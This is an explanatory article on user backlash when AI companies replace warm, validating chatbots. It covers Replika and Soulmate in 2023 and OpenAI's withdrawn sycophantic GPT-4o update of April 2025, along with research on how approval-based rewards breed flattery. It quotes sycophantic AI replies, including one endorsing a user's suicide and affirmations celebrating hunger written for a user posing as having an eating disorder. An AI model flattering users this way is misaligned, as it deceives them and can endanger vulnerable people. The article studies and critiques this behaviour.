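# User protests against less flattering AI models and the pressure to make them warm again

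## How a chatbot gets its personality, and why changing it affects users

Some users protest when an AI company replaces a warm, validating chatbot with a cooler one, and companies have repeatedly made concessions. In the best-known case, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored the old model for paying users within days. Other cases began in 2023 with small apps that sell artificial companions and continued to late 2026. These cases matter for AI safety because companies have a reason to build flattering models if customers pay and campaign for them.

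A chatbot is a product, and the model is the part of it that writes the answers. ChatGPT has kept its name and chat window through many models. Much of the confusion in these disputes comes from people using the same word for the product and the model.

### What sets a chatbot's manner

Developers first train a large language model on a vast body of writing to predict what comes next. This enables it to play many characters by predicting what each of them might say. Further training teaches it to play one character in particular, the "AI Assistant". According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of how firmly models keep to that role, developers typically combine training on curated conversations, human feedback and a written specification of good behaviour.

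The feedback part is preference training, which adjusts a model toward answers that people prefer. Usually, people compare two answers to the same request and pick one. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the developer adjusts the chatbot toward answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it also uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. If raters tend to pick the friendlier answer, the model becomes friendlier even if nobody instructs it to be. It also becomes more agreeable if they tend to pick the answer that agrees with them.

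How strongly raters favour agreeable answers is less clear than people often assume. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded the answers in three public collections of human choices. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by a margin of 10.6 percentage points where hired workers played the user, 8.6 points where real users voted, and only 1.5 points where annotators from five countries chose. Ties were the most common result in all three collections, and the margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user's claim was true. These results weaken the simple explanation that people reward flattery and models learn it. Among real users, however, the margin rose to 23.4 points when the user had made an unfounded claim about a moral or personal matter, and many of the protesters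 talked to their chatbots about personal matters.

Developers also train for personality on purpose. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) describe this "character training" as a critical part of industry practice that academics have hardly studied. They gave three freely downloadable models 11 personas, including humorous, deeply caring and malevolent ones, and report that training shaped the persona more effectively than instructions alone.

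Such training can also change answers outside the personality it was meant for. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its models' growing use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors, which began with GPT-5.1, to the reward meant to encourage "Nerdy", one of the tones users could select. That reward had been giving higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Yet during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions. The goblins were harmless, but a reward for sounding supportive could presumably spread a habit of agreeing with users in the same way, and that would be much harder to detect by counting words.

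The methods described so far change the model itself. A company can also change a chatbot's manner without retraining the model, by rewriting its system prompt. This is a set of standing instructions that the company gives the model before the user's first message. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational on 22 January 2026 through what it called a system prompt update.

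A personality preset, which is a selectable tone applied to the same underlying model, gives the user part of this control. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, defended presets in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, arguing that one default cannot suit everyone. By September 2026 ChatGPT offered Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical in addition to the default. OpenAI's help pages state that the choice changes neither the chatbot's abilities nor its safety rules. They include sample replies to a user who asks whether they are overthinking an hour's silence from someone who has read their message. Friendly answers, "Probably. But that's not a moral failing", and Efficient answers, "You are assuming intent from silence", so both tell the user that an hour's silence proves nothing. Users can also adjust warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use through separate controls, which OpenAI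 describes in *Characteristics in ChatGPT*.

ChatGPT's memory can save facts and preferences from past chats and supply them to the model in new ones, and a saved preference for serious answers can make a playful preset more serious. After a year of use, two people with the same model and settings may have quite different chatbots. Memory also affects how often models agree with users. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points, although their users were invented personas. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar association, but memory profiles made no such difference in Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

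A router may also decide which model answers a given message. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as simplifying ChatGPT to "a single auto-switching system", and in autumn 2025 ChatGPT's router was sending messages that showed acute distress to a different model from the one in use. The chatbot's manner could therefore change mid-conversation, when the user was most upset. The model also depends on the user's subscription. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers have chatted with GPT-6 Sol since October 2026, while users of the free and Go plans have had GPT-6 Luna.

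A user who complains that the chatbot "has changed" may be reacting to a change in any of these layers, and usually cannot find out which.

### Warmth without flattery, and flattery without warmth

Warmth is a friendly, caring, personal manner of speaking. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, through agreement, praise or validation, instead of what is true or in their interests. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone.

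Suppose a user writes that they failed their driving test this morning and cannot stop crying. Examiners have a quota of people to fail, the user goes on, so there was nothing to be done, and they will book another test without taking more lessons. Suppose also that no such quota exists. Four short replies are possible:

| | Honest | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | I'm so sorry, what a rotten end to something you'd worked hard for. There's no quota, though, so the marking sheet should show what went wrong. Shall we go through it before you rebook? | I'm so sorry, you deserved so much better. You're right, they have a quota to fill, and you're obviously a good driver. Rebook and show them! |
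| **Cool** | Examiners have no quota. The marking sheet lists your faults. Practise those before you rebook. | Correct. Examiners must fail a set share of candidates, so the result is no reflection on your driving. More lessons are unnecessary. |

Both warm replies open with sympathy, which the cool ones leave out. Both honest replies deny that there is a quota and send the user back to the marking sheet. The flattering replies confirm the quota, so the user is likely to fail again for the same reason. The sympathy is not sycophantic, because the user really is upset and a reply can acknowledge that without agreeing to anything false. Agreement can also be appropriate. If the examiner had added up the faults wrongly, "you're right" would have been the honest answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore count only inappropriate agreement, meaning agreement where the situation calls for correction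 or resistance.

Readers most easily miss flattery when its tone is cool, because it then sounds like a reference book. An experiment by Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, suggests that users miss it too. In the experiment, 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral in manner, and that either moved toward the participant's opinion or held a balanced position. Moving toward the participant's opinion lowered trust when the chatbot was complimentary and raised it when the chatbot was neutral. The complimentary version included outright praise, which made it partly sycophantic from the start, so the experiment shows little about the effect of kindness alone. The results still suggest that a cooler chatbot is not necessarily less sycophantic, and that its sycophancy may not be easier to notice.

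OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, also distinguishes warmth from sycophancy. The October 2025 version has one section headed "Be warm" and another headed "Don't be sycophantic" (OpenAI, 2025). The assistant should affirm a user's emotional experience without affirming any ungrounded belief that might lead to distress. In one example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. A reply that assures him she will if he is truly sorry breaks the rules, even if it is kindly meant, because the assistant cannot know that. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the assistant may adjust its tone in response to hints in the conversation, but only an explicit instruction should override truthfulness. OpenAI describes these rules as a target that its models do not yet fully meet, and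 some experiments have found that training a model for warmth makes it less accurate.

### Three ways to lose a model

Companies have ordinary reasons for replacing models. Keeping an old model available costs money because it ties up computing hardware. When OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would drop two older models with limited usage, it said this would let it serve its newer ones better. Companies also withdraw models for safety reasons. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. Companies also want to make their products simpler, since a long list of similar names confuses most customers, and a single system that switches between models automatically means they don't have to choose.

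Users lose least when a company replaces only the default model, the one that answers unless they select another. When GPT-5.1 became the default in November 2025, paying subscribers could still pick GPT-5 from a menu for three months, as OpenAI announced in *GPT‑5.1* (2025). OpenAI made a similar offer in May 2026, when GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as the default. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) remarked on that occasion that even subtle changes to a chatbot's tone or memory can trigger backlash. People on the free plan had no such menu, so they lost access to the old model when the default changed.

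Retirement goes further and removes a model from the product. OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 and automatically moved existing conversations to successor models. Users who reopened an old chat still saw its full history, but a different model wrote the next reply.

A model removed from a chatbot may still be available through the API, which lets programmers connect their own software to the model and pay by use. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it made no change to the API at the time. A determined user can reach a retired model this way, but without ChatGPT's system prompt, presets and saved memories, so it may not sound the way they remember. Once the company also closes API access, nobody outside the company can run the model.

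The models at the centre of the protests were all hosted, which means they ran on company computers and sent only text to the user's screen, so users could not take them elsewhere. People can copy their old conversations into a competitor's chatbot, which may then produce a fair imitation, but they cannot copy the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. With an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy running for as long as they like. OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025.

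### Attachment, exit and voice

Many customers find the retirement of a model merely inconvenient, but some grieve because they have become attached to it. They feel a bond with a particular model or persona and experience its loss as a personal one. Sun and Wang review research showing that people respond socially to computers, a tendency older than today's chatbots, and that a compliment from a machine can please them much as one from a person does. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, a study of the 2025 protests, lists design choices that strengthen this response, including a human name, a voice, small talk and a consistent character. Lai also cites Jaime Banks's research on companion apps, which found that users can quickly form deep attachments as they confide in the software and build up a shared history with it. General-purpose chatbots now have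 most of these features, whether or not their makers intended them as companions.

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways a dissatisfied customer can respond. "Exit" means leaving for another supplier, and "voice" means staying and complaining in the hope that the supplier will change its decision. Research on social media platforms, which Lai draws on, has found that collective protest is more likely when a company decides alone, offers few real channels for complaint and has made itself hard to leave. All three conditions apply to a hosted chatbot. In addition, no rival of OpenAI sells GPT-4o, so leaving punishes the company without bringing the model back, and attached users who want it back can only use voice.

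The cases from 2023 onward raise three questions. The first is what the users were attached to, which might be a tone, a habit of agreement, a working routine or the freedom to choose. The second is what the companies did about it. The third, and the hardest, is whether demand rewards flattery. A user who asks for the old model back may miss the sympathy in the warm replies to the failed driver, or may miss being told that the quota was real. A company cannot tell which by counting petitions and cancelled subscriptions.

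## Earlier losses in companion apps: Replika and Soulmate, 2023

In 2023, two years before OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, users of two much smaller apps lost chatbots they had become attached to. Replika's maker changed how its companions behaved in February, and Soulmate shut down in September. Both apps sold companionship, so they are only partly comparable to ChatGPT, but the two cases gave researchers an early chance to study what people do when a company alters or withdraws an artificial companion.

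### What Replika removed and what it gave back

The company Luka launched Replika in 2017 and advertised it as "The AI companion who cares". Basic conversation was free. A subscription cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life and let users choose whether the companion was a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. It also added voice calls and erotic roleplay, in which the companion flirted and exchanged sexual messages with the user. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the app had 2.5 million active users and that roughly half of its users were in a romantic relationship with their companion.

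These companions were often sycophantic too. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* reports that companies design them to show empathy partly by agreeing with users. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and her colleagues read nearly 600 Reddit posts by Replika users from 2017 to 2021 and found that many users praised the app for supporting them and making them feel less alone. But in one exchange, a user asked whether killing themselves would be a good thing, and the app agreed that it would. Sycophancy was therefore a known danger in companion apps, but it did not set off the 2023 protests.

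Those protests began with a decision in Italy, as De Freitas and colleagues recount. On 3 February 2023, the country's data protection regulator ordered Replika to stop handling Italian users' data immediately, after reports that minors could reach sexual content through the app. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue. The company tightened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic roleplay for users of all ages in every country. Companions that had always returned a user's advances now replied, "let's change the subject".

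Users did not know why this had happened or how long it would last. On Reddit and Discord they wrote about "heartbreak" and "sexual rejection", and some said they were "in crisis". Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. The protests were probably about more than the loss of erotic roleplay, a paid feature. Some users of the free version, who had never had it, also complained that their companion's personality had changed, and Luka may have adjusted its filters several times after the first update.

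On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka gave in to its existing users and let everyone who had signed up before 1 February return to their original companion, with erotic roleplay restored. Users who joined later did not get this option. The Italian regulator fined Luka €5 million in 2025. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the app is still banned in Italy, although Scientific American had described it in May 2025 as operating again.

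### Is it still the same companion?

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the reaction to what they call identity discontinuity, the user's perception that the updated companion is no longer the one they knew. The idea comes from psychological research on personal identity, which found that people judging whether someone is still the same person give more weight to moral character and personality than to memories. They judge relatives with neurodegenerative diseases similarly. A Replika could therefore keep its name, face and memories and still seem gone because it treated the user differently.

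Their first two studies measured how strong the attachment was. In one, 101 members of Replika communities on Reddit rated eight relationships for closeness, satisfaction and support. They rated the companion above a close friend on all three, and only a close family member above the companion. They felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so the researchers suspected that these users were more reclusive than average.

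In the other, 120 Replika users imagined that each of seven things had ceased to exist and rated how much they would mourn it on a 100-point scale. Replika averaged 64, against 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. The gap between Replika and the brand was 0.57 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect. Replika also scored above a favourite app, car, voice assistant and game character. Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app or car as by losing Replika, but they expected to mourn the app or car less, so their feelings about Replika were not just a stronger form of customer dissatisfaction. However, users were predicting their reactions to an imagined loss, and the researchers had recruited them through Replika's official channels with the help of its chief executive.

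To study a real loss, the researchers analyzed 12,793 Reddit posts that 3,784 users wrote in January and February 2023. Before the update, the Replika forums had about 93 posts a day, of which software classed 24 as positive and 23 as negative. Afterwards they had 374 a day, with 60 classed as positive and 141 as negative. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. It fell by one point in the same weeks of 2022 and by four points around an unrelated Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general can explain the rise.

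Two of the researchers read 100 of the posts that the software had classed as sad. They found that 65 expressed sadness, 60 connected it with changes in the companion, and 40 described the companion as lost. After the update, posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. Posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321, about five times the number that mentioned mental health problems.

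The posts cannot show whether other kinds of change would have the same effect, so De Freitas and colleagues also ran experiments. In the one closest to the later disputes about ChatGPT, 320 users of various companion apps imagined an update. Some read that their companion thought and acted as before. Others read that it had become cold, had lost interest in deep interactions and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that the company would let them return to the original. They then rated how much they would mourn the original companion, again out of 100:

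| | No way back | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
| **Companion unchanged** | 8 | 16 |
| **Companion turned cold** | 51 | 39 |

People mourned when their companion merely became cold, even though no sexual feature was involved and they mostly regarded it as a friend. The option to return reduced mourning by 12 points, or 0.44 standard deviations, but left it far above the level for an unchanged companion. When the companion had not changed, the same option slightly increased mourning. The researchers suggest that it made people suspect a hidden difference.

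This is the best evidence that concessions like Luka's help, but it is fairly weak. Participants could return to the earlier version as soon as they heard of the change, whereas Replika's users waited seven weeks for that option. The Reddit posts don't cover how users reacted to getting it, because the collection ends in February, before Luka restored anything.

The experiment also offers some support for identity discontinuity as the explanation. Participants who read about the cold companion were much more likely to feel that the original was gone, and this feeling statistically accounted for about 31 points of mourning. But they rated the feeling and the mourning on the same page, so the analysis cannot show that one caused the other. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on these relationships, describes a survey of users soon after the real update,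 in which those who perceived a bigger change in their companion's identity mourned more and reported worse mental health.

Users can mourn a companion even when an upgrade improves it. In another experiment, 302 companion users imagined one of two upgrades, or no change. One upgrade gave the companion a better understanding of language. The other, taken from the film *Her*, let it talk with more than 8,000 people at once and be deeply in love with over 600 of them. Participants agreed that both upgrades made the companion technically more capable. Mourning averaged 14 with no change, 21 after the language upgrade and 40 after the *Her* upgrade. A company that expects gratitude for a more capable model may therefore be surprised, especially if the upgrade also affects the relationship.

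### What the newest version adds

In September 2026 De Freitas and colleagues published a much larger version of this research in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Its main addition is a second real update, OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Boles's article in Harvard University's own news outlet, the researchers compared 54,861 posts from Replika and ChatGPT communities on Reddit in the 30 days before and after each change. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), a theoretical paper about companion robots, reports that the new version also includes seven surveys with 1,452 participants in total.

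| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Negative posts before the update** | 13% | 20% |
| **Negative posts after the update** | 38% | 33% |
| **Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health** | about 20% | about 15% |

Users of both products, including the general assistant, which had never been offered as a romantic partner, wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The reaction was stronger for Replika, but it is hard to say by how much. The daily averages in the 2024 version imply that about a quarter of Replika posts were already negative before the update, not 13%. Both versions put the later figure at 38%, so both show a rise in negativity, but of different sizes. The last row of the table covers only posts that already expressed an attachment-related loss, and it counts words such as "depressed" or "can't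 cope", which are not diagnoses.

De Freitas told Boles that people who post on Reddit are more likely to be heavy users, and that part of the effect may come from other differences, such as having fewer offline friends. He expects the average person to react less strongly.

*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* summarises a broader comparison with similar results, a 2026 preprint by Do, Yuan and colleagues that compiled 30 disruptions of AI companions on several platforms. Immediately after the disruptions, Reddit users expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts. Several of these reactions were worse where the relationship was less continuous and where users had less support through the transition.

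### Soulmate, where nobody could reverse the decision

Replika's users still had a company to complain to, but Soulmate was shutting down. Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI “Soulmate” App Suddenly Shuts Down* reported that users learned in late September 2023 that they had about a week left with their companions. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, noticed people discussing the closure online and saw that she could study a loss as it happened. She obtained ethics approval within about 24 hours and posted a request on the users' forum.

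For the study, published in 2024, 58 users answered open-ended questions in the days before and after the shutdown, describing what was happening, what they had decided to do and how they were coping. Banks sorted the answers into themes. One man, whom Scientific American calls Mike, had created a companion named Anne. "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life," he said. Others were only disappointed, according to Syracuse University's School of Information Studies. The people Banks spoke to knew that they had been talking to software, but she paraphrased them as saying that their feelings about the connection were real even if the connection itself might not be.

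Users described the end as a deletion, a departure or a death. What they did next depended on what they thought the companion was. According to Lai, Banks found that users saw it as a person, an idea, a body of data, a platform or a mere function. Users who thought the persona was portable tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it existed only inside Soulmate grieved for a permanent death. Most of the 58 saved what they could of the persona to rebuild it elsewhere, and many talked with the companion itself to work through the coming loss.

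The study was small and its volunteers came from one forum, so it cannot show how common each reaction was. It does help explain why people who suffer a similar loss can make different demands. Some will be content to rebuild the persona with a competitor, while others will accept only the original.

The week's notice mattered too, because users could save conversations only while the app still worked. *After the lights go out*, a study of Weibo posts about the shutdown of another AI agent, treats the period after an announcement as a distinct phase because users can still save information, discuss substitutes and plan a move. Luka gave its users no such period, though some also tried to recreate their companions on other services. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, state that no platform has yet deliberately designed how such a relationship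 should end. Banks worries that people may grieve deeply without support if those around them do not recognise the loss as legitimate. Some Soulmate users supported each other in forums.

### Protecting some users at the expense of others

*Ethical Tensions in Human-AI Companionship* (Ciriello, Hannon and colleagues, 2024) analyses the Replika case as a set of conflicts between values. According to Lai's summary of the study, users experienced the removal of erotic roleplay as equivalent to the companion's death and judged it a moral wrong rather than a product update.

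One conflict is between companionship and alienation, since an app that relieves loneliness may also draw people further away from others. Another is between the user's autonomy and the company's control. Adults outside Italy had paid for a lawful service and had no say when Luka withdrew it. The last is between usefulness and ethics. Subscribers valued the feature, but the app had exposed minors to sexual content, according to reports the regulator cited, and Luka protected minors in a way that hurt subscribers. It could perhaps have avoided this by checking ages first and removing the feature only for users who failed, but it had 20 days and faced a large fine.

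In a follow-up paper, *A.I., All Too Human A.I* (2025), Ciriello, Chen and colleagues urge regulators to act now, before AI companions repeat and amplify the harms of social media. The Replika case suggests that such action will also cause harm. Poonsiriwong and colleagues expect more abrupt endings as new laws require companies to protect vulnerable users, and those endings will hurt some vulnerable users too.

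### How far the lessons apply to general assistants

Companion apps and assistants overlap more in use than their advertising suggests. *She’s Like a Person but Better* (2025) combined a survey of 204 people with 30 interviews, all with heavy users of ChatGPT or Replika. Some used Replika as a writing assistant and some confided in ChatGPT, and users of both valued a chatbot that was always available and never lost patience. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, reports that model updates can disrupt companions that users have built in ChatGPT. Users try to preserve the relationship by, for example, telling the chatbot how to behave. They had made companions out of a product that OpenAI sold for general use, whereas Replika let users choose "spouse" from a menu.

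They are probably a small share of ChatGPT's users. Boles cites a poll in which 27% of Americans said they use chatbots for personal matters, but that includes anyone who has asked for relationship advice. In a trial with nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users, run by the MIT Media Lab with OpenAI's help, only a small group had emotional or personal conversations, according to Scientific American. Strong attachment also shouldn't be treated as an illness. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of research on altered and lost companions, notes that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on them as a clinical disorder. De Freitas likewise doesn't consider attachment to an AI a problem in itself, since it can make people more resilient, but he sees a risk that a company's decisions can then hurt them.

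People who use a chatbot mainly for work may miss different things from those who use it for companionship. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* proposes that users recognise an AI by what mattered most in their dealings with it. They might recognise a collaborator by its competence and the history of a joint project, and an intimate companion by its emotional responses and the names it uses for them. If so, the same update could be an ordinary new version to one customer and a bereavement to another. The paper presents this as a prediction that nobody has tested directly.

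The evidence from companion apps is weakest on flattery. None of these studies varied how often the companion agreed with its user, so they cannot show whether people would mourn the loss of agreement if the affection stayed. Luka removed sexual conversation, which is neither warmth nor sycophancy, and changing the subject did not make the companion more honest. The experiment on coldness is closer to what users later said about GPT-5, but it concerned a companion that rejected the user, which is much harsher than a cooler tone.

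That gap matters because De Freitas and colleagues use their results to advise companies. They recommend that companies avoid changes that make a companion seem like someone else, and that they offer users a way to return to the earlier version if they do make such changes. This is sensible when a companion has turned cold for no good reason. But some users may recognise their chatbot mainly by its praise and its readiness to take their side. To follow the advice for these users, a company would have to keep the sycophancy or let them return to it.

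## The GPT-4o update that flattered too much, April 2025

Replika's users had protested because their companions turned cold, but in April 2025 ChatGPT's users complained that an update to GPT-4o had made the chatbot too flattering. The flattery was so heavy that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI then published two accounts of the mistake, and journalists later reported what employees remembered. Together, these accounts show how OpenAI released a sycophantic model despite having written rules against sycophancy, partly because users liked it.

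### From release to rollback

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024, and OpenAI had updated its personality several times, usually without telling users much. In August 2024 OpenAI announced an update that it said users tended to prefer, but admitted it could not yet describe exactly how the answers differed. In its notes for 25 April 2025, OpenAI mentioned better handling of memories, improved problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds".

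Users found the changes obvious. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects some of the replies they posted. One user claimed to have saved a toaster from a runaway trolley by sacrificing three cows and two cats, and ChatGPT reassured them that this wasn't "wrong". Another said that a vase reminded him of a certain photographer's work, and ChatGPT called him "an absolute bloodhound of beauty". When somebody complained about the flattery, ChatGPT praised their self-awareness. More worryingly, ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them. The software developer Simon Willison told Fortune (2025) that people might base important decisions on advice that was only meant to make them feel good.

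OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It rewrote the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday 29 April it announced the reversal in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback for answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

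Willison (2025) found that post "relatively thin". He much preferred OpenAI's longer post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which he compared to a good engineering report on a service outage, though the fault was in the model's personality.

### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI uses several reward signals to score a model's answers during training, including user approval, correctness, helpfulness and safety. Their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

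The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no measurements with it, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

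OpenAI was least sure about the role of memory, which it had seen make sycophancy worse in some cases but not in general. Later evidence makes it more plausible that memory contributed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much inappropriate agreement rose when a model received a profile of the user. The rise was largest in GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, at 21.4 percentage points.

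User feedback had also shaped GPT-4o well before April. According to a Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner and colleagues, which Low (2025) reposted under the title *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on it barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one. Some employees warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe. Others noticed the effect on daily use, which one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump.

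### How approval can turn into flattery

A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer when they read it. For example, a user who blames a quota for failing a driving test can give a reply a thumbs-up as soon as it arrives, weeks before a second test shows whether the reply was any good.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this affects training. Suppose that two scores, each out of 10, judge the two warm replies to the failed driver. The quality score measures whether a reply is accurate and useful, and the approval score predicts how likely the user is to click thumbs-up. The honest reply gets 8 for quality and 5 for approval. The flattering one, which confirms the quota, gets 5 for quality and 9 for approval. If *w* is the weight on approval, the total reward is:

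(1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval

| Weight on approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 5.00 | Honest |
| 0.20 | 7.40 | 5.80 | Honest |
| 0.35 | 6.95 | 6.40 | Honest |
| 0.50 | 6.50 | 7.00 | Flattering |

The flattering reply scores higher once the weight on approval passes about 0.43, even though neither reply has changed. The example also shows how several changes can each pass a test and still fail together. Suppose a new thumbs-up signal raises the weight from 0 to 0.20, and two other changes would each add 0.15. Any one or two of them leave the honest reply ahead, but all three bring the weight to 0.50, which puts the flattering reply ahead. Training then makes flattering replies more likely for everyone, including users who never rate a reply.

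Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even if users mostly reward correct agreement, a model may learn to associate agreement in general with reward, and then agree when it should not.

Researchers at Meta ran an experiment of this kind, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model to predict which answers from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji, or "Love Reaction". They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this prediction, and compared them in an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

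| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% |

The changes are relative to a version with no weight on hearts. Safety scores also fell in both. The most visible difference was a more positive, "bubbly" tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, the version with the highest weight began saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes turn after turn. The experiment shows that rewarding approval can change a chatbot's personality and make it somewhat less helpful. It does not show that rewarding approval makes the chatbot sycophantic, because it measured cheerfulness and not agreement with false claims.

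Removing users' clicks from training would not remove the risk either, because companies also use AI models to judge answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rules for desirable qualities such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". A small model trained on them agreed inappropriately about six percentage points more often than one trained on rules that favoured the opposite quality. The researchers had selected qualities likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen ones had mixed effects.

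### Why the tests did not stop the launch

Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions about subjects such as mathematics and coding. The small group of users who got the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

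None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, and its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. OpenAI could have anticipated the problem, since its own Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the model clearly went against the company's stated approach. Anthropic, a competitor, had also found in 2022 that training on human feedback did not remove sycophancy and might encourage models to keep it.

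OpenAI released the update because the numbers were favourable, despite the unease of a few specialists. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers built many candidate versions of the update and A/B tested the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. The winner became known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day, but the article does not give the size of the effect.

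The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, disliked HH. It thought the model was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy. Their account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The discussion may never have become part of the formal review. Either way, the company knew before the launch that some of its specialists had misgivings about how the model spoke to users.

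In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it does not try to hold people's attention but does track whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. HH is a counterexample, since users came back to it more often but OpenAI withdrew it within days for being disingenuous.

A/B tests can detect some kinds of excess. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on Meta's chatbots for social conversation, describes a version that used far more emojis and scored unusually well with the model trained to predict users' preferences. In the live A/B test, people who used this version chatted 2.9% less than with the previous one, and the developers corrected course. The test caught the problem because the new version put users off, but an A/B test that counts preferences and return visits will not filter out flattery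 that users enjoy.

### What OpenAI restored and what it promised

In its posts, OpenAI says only that it went back to "an earlier version" of GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it went back to GG, the version released in late March, to keep that update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names a version from November 2024 instead. Their newspaper account is more likely to be right, since it draws on interviews with employees.

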